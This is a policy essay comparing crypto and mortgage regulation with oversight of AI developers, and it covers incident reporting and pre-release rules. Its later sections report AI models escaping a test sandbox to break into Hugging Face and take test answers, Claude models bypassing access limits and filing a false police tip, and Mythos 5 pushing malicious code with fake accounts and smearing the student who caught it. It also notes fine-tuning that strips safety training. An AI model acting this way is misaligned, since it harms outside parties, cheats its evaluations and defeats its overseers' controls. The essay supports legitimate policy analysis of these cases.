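By then start-ups were raising billions of dollars a year from token sales. The 1946 test depends on the facts of each sale, so the SEC's lawyers had to argue token by token, and there are now far too many for that. CoinGecko, a company that tracks crypto prices, counted about 430,000 tokens in 2021 and roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, more than half of which had already stopped trading. The SEC has fewer than 5,000 staff. Most of these tokens are jokes that someone made in a few minutes, and few people lose much on any one of them, so the count overstates the danger.

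Crypto lending platforms such as BlockFi and Celsius took in customers' crypto, paid interest on it and lent it out, much as a bank does, but without examiners, capital requirements or deposit insurance. State securities regulators acted first, ordering both companies in 2021 to stop offering these accounts. BlockFi settled with the SEC and the states for $100 million in February 2022. Celsius carried on until it froze withdrawals in June 2022, and it owed customers about $4.7 billion when it went bankrupt. Coinbase, a more cautious US exchange listed on the stock market, had dropped a similar product in 2021 after the SEC threatened to sue.

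Stablecoins resemble bank deposits, money-market funds and payment services, each of which has a different supervisor. In November 2021 a group of senior US officials led by the Treasury concluded that no agency had full power over stablecoins and asked Congress for a law. The market had grown nearly sixfold in a year, to about $127 billion, doubling about every five months. That pace is much closer to METR's rate for AI than to nonprime lending's doubling time of 24 months, but growth then slowed. When Congress passed the law in July 2025, the market was worth around $250 billion, about twice its 2021 size. At the 2021 rate it would have grown several hundredfold.

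Exchanges could also operate from wherever supervisors were least likely to reach them. Binance, the largest exchange, did not name a headquarters for years. In 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that Binance's British company had refused to explain how the wider group worked. The regulator concluded that it could not supervise the company effectively. Britain had banned the sale of crypto derivatives to retail customers that January, but people in Britain could still access Binance's main website.

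### How TerraUSD collapsed

Terraform Labs, a company based in Singapore, launched the stablecoin TerraUSD in September 2020. Most stablecoin issuers back their coins with dollars or US government debt. Terraform relied instead on a sister token called Luna, whose price could move freely. Anyone could swap one TerraUSD for $1 worth of newly created Luna, or $1 worth of Luna for one new TerraUSD, and the system destroyed the tokens they handed in.

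If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for $1 worth of Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents. Traders doing this would push TerraUSD back towards a dollar. The mechanism worked only while there were buyers for Luna, and people wanted Luna mainly because they expected TerraUSD to keep growing.

The number of new Luna tokens needed to redeem a given amount of TerraUSD is:

new Luna = dollars of TerraUSD redeemed ÷ price of one Luna

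At the start of May 2022 there were about 345 million Luna, each worth about $80. The table shows how redeeming $1 billion of TerraUSD affects that supply at different Luna prices.

| Price of Luna | New Luna created | Compared with the original 345 million |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 12.5 million | 4% |
| $10 | 100 million | 29% |
| $1 | 1 billion | 2.9 times |
| 1 cent | 100 billion | 290 times |

About three-quarters of all TerraUSD was in Anchor, a lending service developed by Terraform that paid close to 20% a year. On 7 May some large holders sold, and TerraUSD slipped just below a dollar. Depositors began leaving Anchor. Traders swapped TerraUSD for Luna and sold the Luna, which lowered its price, so the next swaps created more Luna per TerraUSD and lowered the price further. The system also limited how much people could swap each day on good terms, so many holders sold TerraUSD for whatever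 buyers would pay.

On 9 May the total value of all Luna fell below that of all TerraUSD. From then on, TerraUSD holders could not all get a dollar back, and anyone who understood this had a reason to sell at once. A foundation set up to support TerraUSD spent almost all of its roughly 80,000 bitcoin trying to hold the price. Within a week there were about 6.5 trillion Luna, each worth a small fraction of a cent, and the two tokens had lost around $40 billion in market value. The economists Jiageng Liu, Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar, who traced the transactions, found that poorer investors got out later and lost more than wealthier, more sophisticated ones.

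TerraUSD had broken its peg once before, in May 2021, when it fell to about 92 cents. It recovered within days because a trading firm, Jump, bought large amounts of TerraUSD to push the price back up, but Terraform said that the mechanism had repaired itself. Over the next year the amount of TerraUSD grew from about $2 billion to more than $18 billion. In 2024 a jury in a case brought by the SEC found Terraform and its founder, Do Kwon, liable for fraud. Kwon later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a 15-year sentence.

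The loop was visible to anyone who read the swap rule, but discovering why the price recovered in 2021 required the power to demand Terraform's or Jump's records. Singapore's financial regulator said after the collapse that it had neither licensed nor regulated Terraform. The SEC had been investigating a different Terraform product, tokens that tracked US share prices, and Kwon fought its subpoena in court.

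### What FTX's customers and supervisors could not see

FTX, an exchange run from the Bahamas, stopped withdrawals on 8 November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy three days later, about $8 billion short. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. Many customers who thought they were depositing dollars with FTX were sending them to bank accounts Alameda controlled. FTX's software also let Alameda, unlike ordinary customers, take its account far below zero, and Alameda used this to spend customers' money on investments, loan repayments and property.

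Customers saw a balance on a screen, which stayed the same whether or not FTX still had the coins. FTX's website also showed the size of an insurance fund, but Gary Wang, a co-founder, testified that FTX's software produced that figure partly with a random number.

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's accounts. Much of its wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had issued, so Alameda's safety depended on confidence in FTX, much as TerraUSD had depended on Luna. Four days later Binance's chief executive said Binance would sell its FTT. Customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars, and FTX could not pay.

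The CFTC supervised one small part of the FTX group, LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX bought in 2021. CFTC rules required LedgerX to keep customers' money separate, and the money was still there after the bankruptcy. But the CFTC had no power to examine Alameda or the main exchange. The group had more than 100 companies, and no supervisor was responsible for all of them. In 2023 Michael Hsu, who then led the OCC, compared FTX with BCCI, a bank that had split itself between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud. Bank supervisors responded to BCCI by agreeing that one authority should oversee each international bank as a whole, but crypto exchanges had no such arrangement.

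Limits on which products regulators could supervise were only part of the problem. The Bahamian securities regulator had registered FTX's local company in 2021 and had legal power over it, but it learned of the missing money only as the exchange was failing.

### How long the new laws took

Japan had both the earliest failure and the earliest law. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, went bankrupt in February 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of customers' bitcoins. From April 2017 exchanges had to register with Japan's Financial Services Agency and keep customers' assets separate from their own. Thieves then took about $530 million from another exchange, Coincheck, in January 2018, while its application for registration was pending. From May 2020 a tougher law required exchanges to hold customers' money in trust and keep nearly all customers'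 coins offline.

FTX's Japanese subsidiary had to follow these rules. The agency ordered it to suspend business on 10 November 2022, and its customers could withdraw their assets from 21 February 2023. Customers of the main exchange got nothing until February 2025, when the bankruptcy administrators began paying them the 2022 value of their coins plus interest, though the price of Bitcoin had risen about fivefold in the meantime.

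The European Commission proposed its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020. Under MiCA, an exchange needs a licence to serve EU customers. The issuer of any coin that promises a value in dollars or euros must hold reserves to back it, so TerraUSD could not have qualified. But TerraUSD rose and collapsed while legislators were still negotiating the regulation. In the United States, the stablecoin law of July 2025 requires issuers to hold a dollar of cash or similarly safe assets for each dollar of coins. For coins that depend on a sister token, as TerraUSD did, it requires only a Treasury study.

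| Change to the perimeter | Starting point | Takes effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's exchange law | Mt. Gox fails, February 2014 | April 2017 | 37 |
| Japan's tougher version | Coincheck theft, January 2018 | May 2020 | 27 |
| MiCA, stablecoins | Proposal, September 2020 | June 2024 | 45 |
| MiCA, exchanges and other firms | Proposal, September 2020 | December 2024 | 51 |
| US stablecoin law | Officials ask Congress to act, November 2021 | January 2027 at the latest | 62 |

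These periods are only roughly comparable because they start from different kinds of event, and none includes the time the product had already been spreading. Even so, none is longer than the Federal Reserve's delay over exotic mortgages, which the Fed could have ended without a new law.

US agencies are still working on the rules for stablecoins. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the head of the OCC said in August 2026 that the agency would issue its final rule by November and be ready to process applications in January.

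Congress has not settled who supervises the rest of the US market. The Clarity Act would define regulators' jurisdictions over crypto, and the House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. The Senate Banking Committee approved it in May 2026, by 15 votes to 9 according to COIN360 (2026), after a dispute between crypto companies and banks had delayed it. In July the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, surprised the industry by lowering expectations of a quick vote (Roberts, 2026). On 15 September a motion to begin debate failed by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Two House Democrats have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in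 2027*, 2026).

Meanwhile the agencies have tried to settle the boundary themselves. In March 2026 the SEC and the CFTC sorted crypto-assets into five classes, of which only "digital securities" remain under federal securities law. Bitcoin, ether, Solana and XRP fall outside it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Companies can now see which tokens the SEC will leave alone, but the interpretation does not give the CFTC power to supervise the exchanges where people buy them, and later commissioners could change it. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has acknowledged that durable rules depend on Congress, according to Quinn Emanuel, another law firm.

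### Did enforcement drive crypto offshore?

For nearly a decade, the SEC regulated crypto mainly through informal guidance and lawsuits, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New “Regulation Crypto Assets”*. In August 2026 the agency proposed its first set of rules written for crypto fundraising. Announcing them, Atkins said that companies had faced "an activist SEC weaponized against this asset class", which he blamed for uncertainty and for innovation moving abroad (Wealth Professional's *Atkins* (2026)).

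The complaint that the SEC's rules were unclear has some merit. Coinbase formally asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for crypto, the SEC refused, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court found that it had not adequately explained why. In 2023 a judge ruled that Ripple had broken securities law when it sold the token XRP directly to institutions, but not when it sold XRP on exchanges. A company could hardly have predicted that distinction from the SEC's guidance. If uncertainty keeps honest firms out of a market, their customers may go to worse firms such as FTX, whose main exchange was officially closed to Americans but open to most of the world.

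But some firms went offshore to avoid rules that were clear. In 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to violating US anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws. According to the SEC, Binance's chief compliance officer told a colleague in 2018 that the company was running an unlicensed securities exchange in the United States. This was regulatory arbitrage, which clearer rules on token sales would probably not have prevented.

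Japan's experience also suggests that a supervisor can act without first classifying every token. Its 2017 law applied to the businesses that held customers' coins, so the Financial Services Agency could protect an exchange's customers while lawyers argued about the tokens. The law may have discouraged some exchanges from staying in Japan. Coinbase and Kraken, two large US exchanges, closed their Japanese operations in early 2023, although both blamed market conditions.

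### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The perimeter for AI is clearest at the point of sale. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened before that point.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to an isolated network that could fetch software packages only through an internal service. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and copied them, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

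Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July while the incident was under way. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The think tank cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that the EU AI Act requires developers of models already on the market to report serious incidents, while its research exemption covers testing before then. For the prototype alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

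*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains how the Act may have applied anyway. Sol was on the market by the time the models compromised Hugging Face, so its part in the attack could trigger the duty to report serious incidents. Any useful report on Sol would then have to describe the prototype too. A second obstacle is that the Act defines a "serious incident" as one causing death or serious injury, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property might fit the attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice that OpenAI signed also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is legally binding.

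OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but not an earlier one in May, when its agents flooded a public library of code for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. If OpenAI had launched Sol a few weeks later, the AI Office would have had a much weaker claim to a report on the Hugging Face incident.

California, New York and Illinois also require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, three of the four categories require actual physical injury or enormous damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did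 not apply to the incident. Politico reported that it did not trigger California's law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, on the technology news site TNW. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would need the facts in a report to know whether the developer had to send one.

Ordinary US computer-crime law is also a poor fit, because it punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and OpenAI says nobody at the company intended the models to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face could still sue for damages.

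The AI Office's position resembled the CFTC's at FTX, where the CFTC had power over LedgerX while the money was disappearing elsewhere in the group. The AI Office had power over Sol, and could extend that power to the prototype mainly because Sol had operated alongside it.

### Should the rules cover models before release?

According to LexBlog, California's law already requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But each developer chooses which assessments to carry out, so a company that is less thorough has less to report.

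LawAI proposes that California require a report whenever a model evades its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. It also proposes extending the duty to all of a large developer's models. The law now covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the prototype was one of them. As methods improve, smaller training runs are likely to produce better models, so a threshold based on training would exempt increasingly capable ones. The change would resemble Japan's approach to crypto, because the duty would depend on the firm.

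Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, told Mission Local that an earlier, stricter bill would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI now wants the current law strengthened. Because it has already disclosed an embarrassing incident, it has some interest in making its competitors do the same, but that does not make the proposal wrong.

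The best reason to exempt research is that developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, often with the safeguards off, and the AI Act requires such tests of the most advanced models. If every odd result led to an official inquiry, developers might test less. A duty to report that a model has left its test environment would be much narrower and would seldom apply to a well-run test. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum requirements so that a company cannot avoid reporting by skipping its risk assessments. LawAI also suggests shielding companies from penalties when they report, as aviation authorities do.

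The Hugging Face case was unusually easy to notice because the victim was a technology company with its own security team. A less capable victim might not have noticed anything, and without a duty to report, officials would have depended entirely on the developer to tell them.

### Open-weight and modified models

A developer that publishes a model's weights in the EU has to meet the Act's duties for the most advanced models, even if the model is free. These duties are hard to enforce. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which developers ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol in a blind coding test, according to TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. An order to withdraw such a model would not reach the copies already downloaded.

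An offshore exchange is easier to stop than a released AI model, because it must keep operating and needs banks and customers. A closer comparison is Tornado Cash, a program that mixes crypto payments so that outsiders cannot trace them. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the parts of the program that nobody could alter or control, because they were nobody's property. Prosecutors could still charge its developers, and a jury convicted one in 2025, but the program kept working.

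When someone modifies a model, it becomes unclear who is responsible for it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model normally becomes its legal provider only if the alteration used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Changing a model's behaviour can take far less. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Someone who did this to an open-weight model would not count as its provider, and the original developer could say that it had never released the altered version. The threshold is sensible for the thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, since few of them could carry out the safety assessments the Act demands, but the computing power used to change a model is a poor guide to how dangerous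 the change is.

Regulators could instead place duties on the companies that distribute or run open-weight models, as Japan did with crypto exchanges. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who use it rent computing power or go through a company that hosts it. Regulators can find and fine those companies. The duties would not cover smaller open-weight models, because users can run them at home.

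## Warning signs and why they were not acted on

If developers had to report every time a model escaped from a test environment, officials would learn of problems sooner. But in the mortgage boom, lenders, rating agencies and several parts of the US government all had evidence that home loans were getting worse, and most carried on as before.

### What counts as a warning sign

A warning sign is something that can be observed before the harm occurs and that bears on a decision someone can make. The payment jump in an option ARM was one, because anyone could calculate it from the loan's terms and an examiner could tell the bank to check that borrowers could afford it. TerraUSD's first fall below a dollar, a year before it collapsed, was a warning sign for investors, who could sell, but it was of little use to Singapore's regulator, which had no power over the company.

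A warning sign, such as the fact that a third of a bank's borrowers could not afford the higher payment, stays true whatever house prices do, whereas a forecast that prices will fall can be wrong even if every fact behind it is right. In August 2005 analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on subprime loans in five scenarios. They calculated that the loans would lose about 17% of their value if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, and they gave that scenario a 5% chance. Lehman's forecast would have reassured a supervisor, but its estimate of the losses if prices fell would have given the supervisor good reason to worry.

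Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. After a disaster, reporters can find someone who predicted it, and people forget the equally confident warnings about products that turned out well. A fair test of a warning uses only the data that existed at the time.

### Six years of worsening loans

Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert (2011) came closest to such a test. They used a private firm's loan-by-loan records, covering about half of all US subprime mortgages made between 2001 and 2007, to find out whether each year's loans were worse than the last. They could not tell from the raw figures, because few borrowers default while house prices are rising. Someone who falls behind can sell the house or refinance, so a bad loan looks much like a good one.

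Demyanyk and Van Hemert therefore built a statistical model of the chance that a borrower would be seriously behind on payments, or in foreclosure, a year after taking out the loan. The model included the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, the proof of income, the interest rate, local unemployment and the change in local house prices. They removed the part of the change in each year's default rate that these factors explained. A rise in what remained meant that the loans had become worse in ways these factors did not capture.

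Suppose that 8% of the loans made in each of two years are in trouble after twelve months, but house prices rose much faster in the second year. If the model shows that the faster rise should have cut the rate to 5%, the second year's loans are three percentage points worse than the first year's, even though the two rates are equal.

By this measure, loan quality fell for six years in a row before the crisis, but rapid house price growth between 2003 and 2005 hid the decline. Demyanyk and Van Hemert found that the decline was already clear in the data available at the end of 2005. They also found signs that the firms packaging the loans knew something was wrong, since borrowers with small deposits paid more interest than others and the gap widened over the period.

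The study is only indirect evidence about option ARMs because it covers subprime loans. GAO found that 70% of those had a fixed rate for two or three years and an adjustable one afterwards. The 2005 test uses old data, but the two economists designed it after the market had turned, when they knew to adjust for house prices. An analyst in 2005 could have run the same calculation but would have needed a reason to think of it.

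Bad loans and falling house prices together caused the defaults. The Cleveland Fed's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009), an article for general readers, goes too far in arguing that falling prices only revealed the bad loans. Demyanyk and Van Hemert themselves found that weak house prices contributed heavily to defaults on loans made in 2006 and 2007. The average 2006 loan also defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004, and a gradual loosening of standards can't explain so large a change. Still, a supervisor could do something about the loans but very little about house prices.

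### What GAO could see in September 2006

The title of GAO's September 2006 report on exotic mortgages described the loans' "Impact on Defaults" as "Unclear". This was accurate, since most of the loans had not yet reached the jump in payments.

In 2006 GAO reported that lenders had started selling these loans to people with lower credit scores, smaller deposits, larger debts relative to their income and less proof of what they earned. About 58% of the option ARMs that lenders securitised in 2005 came from California, so a fall in that state's house prices could hurt most of them at once. In 2010 GAO found that three of these traits, low credit scores, small deposits and incomplete proof of income, were associated with more defaults among nonprime loans made from 2004 to 2006.

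Federal officials told GAO in 2006 that most banks were managing the risk from the mortgages, either by diversifying their assets or by selling and securitising the loans. Their answer was sensible for a single bank but did not show that the banking system was safe, because some of the buyers were other banks. By the end of 2009, 1.4 million nonprime loans were at least 90 days behind on payments or in foreclosure.

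Before making the loan, the bank could have found out its terms and the customer's income. These were enough to tell whether the customer could make the later payments, so officials did not need to know how many borrowers would default.

### Fraud reports and emails at S&P

In September 2004 Chris Swecker, who ran the FBI's criminal investigations, told reporters that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic. He hoped the FBI could prevent a problem as damaging as the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. US banks have to report suspected crimes to the Treasury, and their reports of mortgage fraud rose from about 7,000 in the 2003 financial year to more than 35,000 in 2006. Many independent mortgage companies did not have to file them, so the true number of suspected frauds was probably much higher.

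The FBI could investigate people who lied on loan applications, but it had no authority over lending standards. It also had few agents to spare because it had moved many to counter-terrorism after 2001. In 2007 about 120 agents worked on mortgage fraud, compared with roughly 1,000 who had worked on the savings and loan cases. Reports of mortgage fraud could also have shown bank supervisors that lenders were no longer checking what borrowers told them.

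Staff at the rating agency S&P were also worried about risky mortgages, according to emails from September 2006 published by the Senate subcommittee that investigated Washington Mutual. One employee found the situation frightening and blamed greed, unregulated brokers and imprudent lenders. Another thought a new banking crisis might be coming.

Private emails are limited evidence because a large firm produces a huge number of them, investigators pick out the most striking, and some employees are pessimistic in any year. S&P's official conduct is better evidence. In 2006 it adopted a stricter model for rating new mortgage securities, according to the subcommittee, but did not use it to rerate those it had already rated. It preferred to wait until the loans behind them performed badly. S&P and Moody's began their mass downgrades in July 2007, ten months after the emails.

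### Why the signs led to so little

The most persuasive argument for leaving lenders alone was that they were doing well. Washington Mutual was profitable and its customers were making their payments, so its examiners' complaints could seem minor. Much of that success came from rising house prices, which neither the bank nor its supervisor controlled. Something similar may apply to AI, as METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because they still had limited capabilities. If so, a good safety record is partly due to those limits, which shrink with each new model.

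The evidence was also scattered. The FBI had the fraud reports, federal bank agencies had the examination files, states licensed the independent lenders, and rating agencies had details of the loans in each pool. No official had the job of combining this evidence. Better coordination would probably have helped with the independent lenders, but not with Washington Mutual, where the Office of Thrift Supervision had found the problems itself.

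The OTS was not required to issue a formal order against Washington Mutual, however many serious deficiencies its examiners recorded. After each new finding, officials could give the managers a little more time. Some bank rules tighten automatically when a measure such as capital crosses a set level, but no such trigger applied to Washington Mutual's lending standards.

Acting would also have brought officials immediate trouble, while waiting seemed safe. An official who restricted option ARMs in 2005 would within weeks have faced angry lenders and buyers who could no longer afford a house. If the restriction had worked, nobody could have counted the foreclosures it prevented, and critics would have called it unnecessary. The harm from waiting came up to three years later and fell mostly on other people.

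The missing threshold and the uneven costs probably mattered most, because they kept the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) from acting even when its own files contained the evidence.

### How often a warning would be false

Supervisors who act on every sign will restrict many harmless products. Suppose that 5% of new products are harmful, and that a warning sign appears in 80% of the harmful ones but also in 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 products, the numbers are:

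| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged products, about 17%, are harmful. The sign is still informative, since a flagged product is more than three times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But most of the alarms are false because safe products far outnumber harmful ones. If only 1% of products were harmful, just 4% of the flagged ones would be.

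How a supervisor should respond to a flagged product depends on how burdensome the response is. Banning all 230 would stop 40 harmful products and 190 safe ones, which is worthwhile only if a harmful product does at least 4.75 times as much damage as a needless ban. Asking the firm some questions is far less of a burden, so it makes sense even though only 17% of flagged products are harmful. The supervisor could then ban only the products that also fail a second check. If that check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 46% of the products that fail both are harmful, but 18 of the 50 harmful products stay on the market. Two tests of the same AI model are seldom independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

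These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for mortgages or AI, but they give a sense of the workload. In early 2026, seven leading developers were together releasing about 46 flagship models a year. At the same error rates, a supervisor would flag about 11 of those, two of them harmful. An office of 71 people could perhaps investigate 11 models properly, but not if it also had to check every minor variant.

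### OpenAI's caution over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and released a version with less than a tenth of the parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

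Some researchers accused OpenAI from the start of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, which suggested that a determined group could get round the delay. Many people later judged the caution excessive, particularly once much more capable models came into everyday use.

OpenAI's concern about GPT-2 counts as a warning sign, because its staff could see how convincing the text was and had to decide whether to release the model. They also chose a limited response that they could reverse at any time, which would not have been true of publishing the model's parameters. The delay lasted nine months, and OpenAI had said in advance that it would review its approach after six. If most flagged products are safe, a sensible policy will produce many cases like GPT-2, so one harmless outcome does not show that OpenAI chose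 badly. It is also hard to know how harmless the outcome was, since few people would notice if a spammer used GPT-2.

Supervisors who raise false alarms could also lose credibility, as developers have. Critics still bring up GPT-2 when a developer warns that a new model is dangerous.

### Claude's false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists actions that Claude models took on real websites against the company's wishes. It describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact minimal.

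In one case, Anthropic told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

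The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model sent it on 18 July and that Anthropic found it in its own logs 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

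Anthropic had overlooked evidence in its logs before. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic noticed the gap only in August, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the missing set contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months and had begun selling the finished model in that time.

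Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. The first scan flagged more than two million transcripts for every break-in found, so the second reading was workable only because a machine did it. But Claude was checking the behaviour of other Claude models and might share their blind spots. The police tip was either outside the search or not serious enough to count.

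These cases also share a pattern that Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A single false tip is trivial, but the same behavior would matter a good deal in a model with access to a company's payments, so it bears on how much freedom customers should give these models.

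### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar accident in July and noticed it much faster. It was testing how well models could hack, with open internet access and with some safety filters switched off. AISI explains in its *Incident Report* that it works under such permissive conditions to find out what the models can do. AISI had not explicitly told the models what they must not do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

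Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Cyber Daily reported that these came from 10 of 122 test runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

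AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity on 28 July. It stopped the tests, told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day and published an account a week later. It knows of no real-world harm. But an outsider protected the software project. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer, and the model used a second account to discredit him, according to SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

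| Incident | Happened | Operator noticed | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a real system | January | August | 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |
| Mythos 5 and others act against real targets in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

AISI was watching one small set of tests that it knew to be dangerous, while Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts, so the comparison favours AISI. Still, it suggests that an operator can notice such behaviour within days if someone is looking.

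### Reporting deadlines

California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer should send a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. After that it should send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

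All these periods start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. The false tip almost certainly fell outside both sets of rules, because it hurt nobody. But even if California's 15-day limit had applied, Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare, and the police would still have waited 81 days. A deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the delay after discovery. It also slightly favours developers who don't search their logs, since they may never face a deadline. A rule on how soon developers must review the logs of risky tests would address the longer delay before discovery.

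Too many reports would also be a problem. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September alone, according to Fortune. If every odd result reached an official, the serious ones could get lost among the rest, as the FBI's fraud reports did. LawAI's proposal for a reporting duty limited to models that evade controls or attack someone would keep the number of reports down.

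### Which signs led to a decision

After two of the 2026 incidents, the operators changed how they ran their tests. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until its monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and said it would restart them only with tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the tests and a review of their design. It resumed most testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had published its conditions in August, so outsiders could compare them with the steps it reported in October, whereas mortgage supervisors had set no such conditions for Washington Mutual.

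Both decisions concern how to test models safely, not whether the model should be on sale, although AISI's later work bears on that question. AISI (2026) examined how the models' failure to act as intended contributed to the incident. It argues that such failures matter beyond testing, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such conduct less likely. AISI has no power to order a developer to alter or withhold a model, so Anthropic decides for itself whether the change is sufficient.

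Officials do not have to make a decision when they receive an incident report. California's emergency office must collect reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised summary every year, but the law does not require any official to respond to a particular kind of incident. The EU's AI Office can respond with questions, tests, fines or a recall, and chooses case by case. It could announce in advance which events would lead it from one step to the next. For instance, a second break-in by the same developer's models within a year could automatically lead to an outside inspection of the developer's test systems. An inspection is much less of a burden on a developer than a ban, so it would be acceptable for the Office to order unnecessary ones fairly often.

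## Controlling the product: approval before release, restriction after it

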